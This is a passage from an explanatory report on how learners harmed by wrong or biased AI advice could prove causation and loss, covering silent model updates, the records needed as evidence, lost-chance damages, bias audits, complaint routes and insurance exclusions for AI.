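If the company asks its assistant the same question in court and gets the right deadline, that proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 2023 models in which repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

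The company may also have changed the model since the student used it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine AI companies and found that none of the seven with a public chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model was answering. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

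A company can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or search tool without changing the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a model whose database code passed every test one day and failed one the next. An unannounced change could explain this, but the test was small, so ordinary variation could too.

The Taskforce's statement suggests that experts could run simulations to help prove what caused a harm. If they asked the student's question 1,000 times and got the false deadline 300 times, the company would struggle to argue that the error was rare. But the experts would need the original model, instructions and source documents. OpenAI plans to shut down its GPT-4.1 model on 14 January 2027, after which outside experts may be unable to repeat a conversation with it.

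These records would fill most of the gaps:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Full conversation with date and time | What the learner asked and how the assistant replied |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a later test used the same model |
| Product maker's instructions and filters | Whether the product maker contributed to the error |
| Documents the assistant retrieved | Whether the college's own page was wrong |
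| Dated changes, test results and complaints | What the company knew, and when |

Some of this is already technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, identifies each version by a *content hash*, a code calculated from its files that changes if the files change. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies they examined.

Keeping every conversation for years would create privacy risks, particularly for learners like the women in Afghanistan. A product maker could instead give the learner a digitally signed copy of the conversation, with the date and model version. She could keep it or delete it, and the maker could later confirm it was genuine without storing her words.

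### Whether the advice made a difference

A court will usually ask whether the student would have suffered the loss *but for* the bad advice. If she had already decided not to apply for a course, being told a false entry requirement did not cause her to miss out on it.

A claimant's own statement that she followed the advice is weak evidence. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed health, careers or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group who had discussed only hobbies. The control chats may also have contained useful suggestions, but the study can't show how many people would have done the same things anyway.

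People can also find advice convincing without changing what they do. In an experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than another participant's. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

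A company could use this result against a woman who says a chatbot lowered her salary target. It is less relevant to a false entry requirement, because that gives a student a new reason not to apply. Salary targets may also influence people more than advice about charity does. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how they bargain and what they get, although their own study didn't test whether anyone followed the AI's advice.

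English law sometimes relaxes the but-for test. In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), workers with an asbestos-related cancer couldn't prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts haven't extended this approach beyond personal injury, so a student who lost money or a university place can't rely on it.

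### A false entry requirement

Suppose a university's chatbot tells a prospective student that its nursing degree requires chemistry. The degree doesn't, but she believes the chatbot and doesn't apply. A single chat transcript, together with a dated copy of the real requirements, can prove the error. A half-written application and a message telling a friend why she gave up would help show that she would otherwise have applied.

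The applicant can't prove that the university would have accepted her, but English law doesn't always require that. In Chaplin v Hicks (1911), 50 contest finalists were competing for 12 acting jobs, and the theatre manager didn't give one of them reasonable notice of her interview. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 for her lost chance, although nobody could say whether she would have won. Courts now take a similar approach to some claims over negligent advice. The applicant must show that she would probably have applied, and the court then estimates her chance of getting in.

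If 60% of applicants with her grades get a place, and starting a year late costs her £12,000 in earnings, her claim is worth about £7,200. A court could award less if she discovered the mistake in time to apply late and chose not to. She would still have to prove that the university was careless. American courts are less consistent about compensating people for a lost chance, and many would require her to show she would probably have got the place.

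### A lower salary target

Now suppose a career assistant tells a woman to ask for $150,000. Nothing in the transcript is false, so she would have to show that the assistant gives lower figures to women. The October 2026 audit by Born and colleagues found effect sizes of 0.14 to 0.56, depending on the model. An effect size, *d*, is the gap between the average answers to men and women divided by the typical spread of the answers. If both sets of answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the probability that a random answer to a man is higher than a random answer to a woman is

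P = Φ(d/√2)

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The result is 54% for the smallest effect and 65% for the largest, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

If a woman's male friend asked the same question and got a higher figure, she would learn very little about whether the model is biased. This would happen half the time with an unbiased model and about 65% of the time with the most biased one. She would learn even less from her own transcript alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 50 answers for each sex from the most biased model and about 800 from the least biased.

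Valuing her loss is just as uncertain. If the audit's average gap of $5,820 reduced her pay in the first year and then grew by 3% a year, the total over ten years would be

$5,820 × (1.03¹⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $66,700

This is an upper illustration for a gap of that size, not an estimate of damages, because it assumes that:

- her assistant had the average gap, although the gap varied widely between models;
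- bias lowered her own answer by the full $5,820;
- she asked for the recommended salary and would have asked for the higher one;
- the employer would have paid the whole difference without cutting anything else;
- she worked full-time for ten years, and no promotion or job change closed the gap;
- the court ignored tax and the lower present value of future pay.

Discounting future pay by 3% a year cancels the growth and leaves $58,200. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that the employer would have paid more, the lost chance is worth $5,820.

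The harm can still be large across many users. If 10,000 women received the lower target and one in ten lost $5,820 in the first year as a result, the total loss would be $5.8 million, but nobody could identify the 1,000 women who lost it. Separate lawsuits would recover almost none of that money. An audit can reveal the pattern, and a regulator can order the company to correct it without identifying each victim.

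Group claims let people share the cost of an audit and its experts. EU law allows approved consumer organisations to seek compensation on behalf of many people, but a court would still need a fair way to divide the money. In the United States, arbitration clauses often block group claims.

### Audits that go out of date

An audit can also become unreliable as evidence, because companies keep changing their models. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five companies to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and twice in autumn 2026, making 248,400 queries in all. Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly even though its name had not.

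The models favoured founders from elite universities in every round, but the size and form of the bias changed. Among founders who got funding, DeepSeek's old model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more on average than the others, and its new model gave them about €9,000 more. But the gap in the share of founders who got any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit that measured only the amounts would have recorded an improvement. Similarly, a career assistant could stop suggesting lower salaries to women but still steer them towards part-time work.

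Facchini recommends testing successive models from the same company, recording which version gave each answer, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. This seems better than auditing once a year, though Facchini repeated each 2026 test only once and couldn't rule out ordinary variation between runs. The study also covered investment decisions rather than advice.

Outside auditors face legal obstacles too. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restricted or could discourage performance testing. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

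### Where a learner can complain

| Route | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report button | May get the error fixed | Usually no right to a reply or payment |
| School or college complaint | May reopen an application or correct a record | The institution judges its own conduct |
| Ombudsman | Independent review, usually free | Covers only certain organisations and complaints |
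| Regulator | Can investigate and change a product for everyone | Often doesn't resolve individual cases |
| Small claims court | Can order payment | The learner must prove her case, and claims have a maximum value |

Complaining to the college is usually the best first step when its own chatbot gave the wrong information. Accepting a late application could be worth more to the student than compensation and cost the college very little. If ChatGPT gave the wrong deadline, the college may still help, but it has less reason to make an exception.

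An ombudsman's rules can exclude people who need its help. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator reviews complaints from university students in England and Wales, but generally can't consider complaints about admissions. An applicant misled by a chatbot therefore probably couldn't use it, though a student misled about a module might be able to.

Jake Moffatt won a small claims case against Air Canada. In England, the usual limit for small claims is £10,000, so the nursing applicant's £7,200 claim would fit. The salary claim is poorly suited to small claims because the expert evidence could cost more than the woman might win.

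Reporting a problem to the company may achieve nothing. Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). A few described deflection, blame or silence when they reported harm. One said that a lead developer told users they must have prompted the unwanted behaviour themselves. Another had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month.

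The interviewees were adults recruited from Reddit communities, not learners, and the researchers didn't ask the companies for their side. The interviews can't show how often companies ignore complaints. But a student reporting bad career advice could easily get the same response, so she should complain in writing and keep a copy. A report button would be more useful if it gave her a case number, saved the conversation and set a deadline for a reply.

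### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect reports of harm so that others can learn from them. The OECD's entry on Berufsinfomat, the Austrian career chatbot, lists women among those affected and identifies possible economic, psychological and human rights harms. Another employment service could use the entry to decide what to test. A claimant could cite it as evidence that an agency that later used a similar chatbot should have known about the risk.

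The entry is much less useful for proving an individual's loss. Its AI-generated summary counts the harm as having occurred on the grounds that biased advice could affect users' careers. It doesn't identify anyone who changed their plans or record any compensation. A database that relies on news articles will also miss most cases in which an AI gives someone a wrong deadline, because these rarely make the news.

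The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities about serious incidents, including some breaches of fundamental rights. This duty probably won't cover most career chatbots that people use on their own. Regulators could fill the gap by requiring companies to report errors that affect many learners, even if each learner's loss is small.

### Whether insurance will pay

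A student who wins against a small company may depend on its insurer to pay. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Insurers are now adding AI exclusions, partly because one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims and insurers have little past data for setting prices.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. If the maker of an AI chemistry tutor had this exclusion in its policy, the insurer could refuse to pay for a student's lung injury.

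General liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses, so a claim over a false deadline is more likely to come under *errors and omissions* insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through these policies too. Policies that don't mention AI can also lead to disputes, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

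John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His concern is reasonable, even though brokers earn money by arranging cover. If "arising out of" has a broad meaning, an insurer might refuse a claim because a human counsellor used AI to draft one paragraph of her advice.

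An exclusion in the maker's insurance policy doesn't cancel the maker's liability, but it can leave a student who wins in court with a judgment the maker can't afford to pay. Before buying a career assistant, a college should therefore check whether the maker's errors and omissions policy, including its exclusions, covers false AI advice that causes only financial loss.
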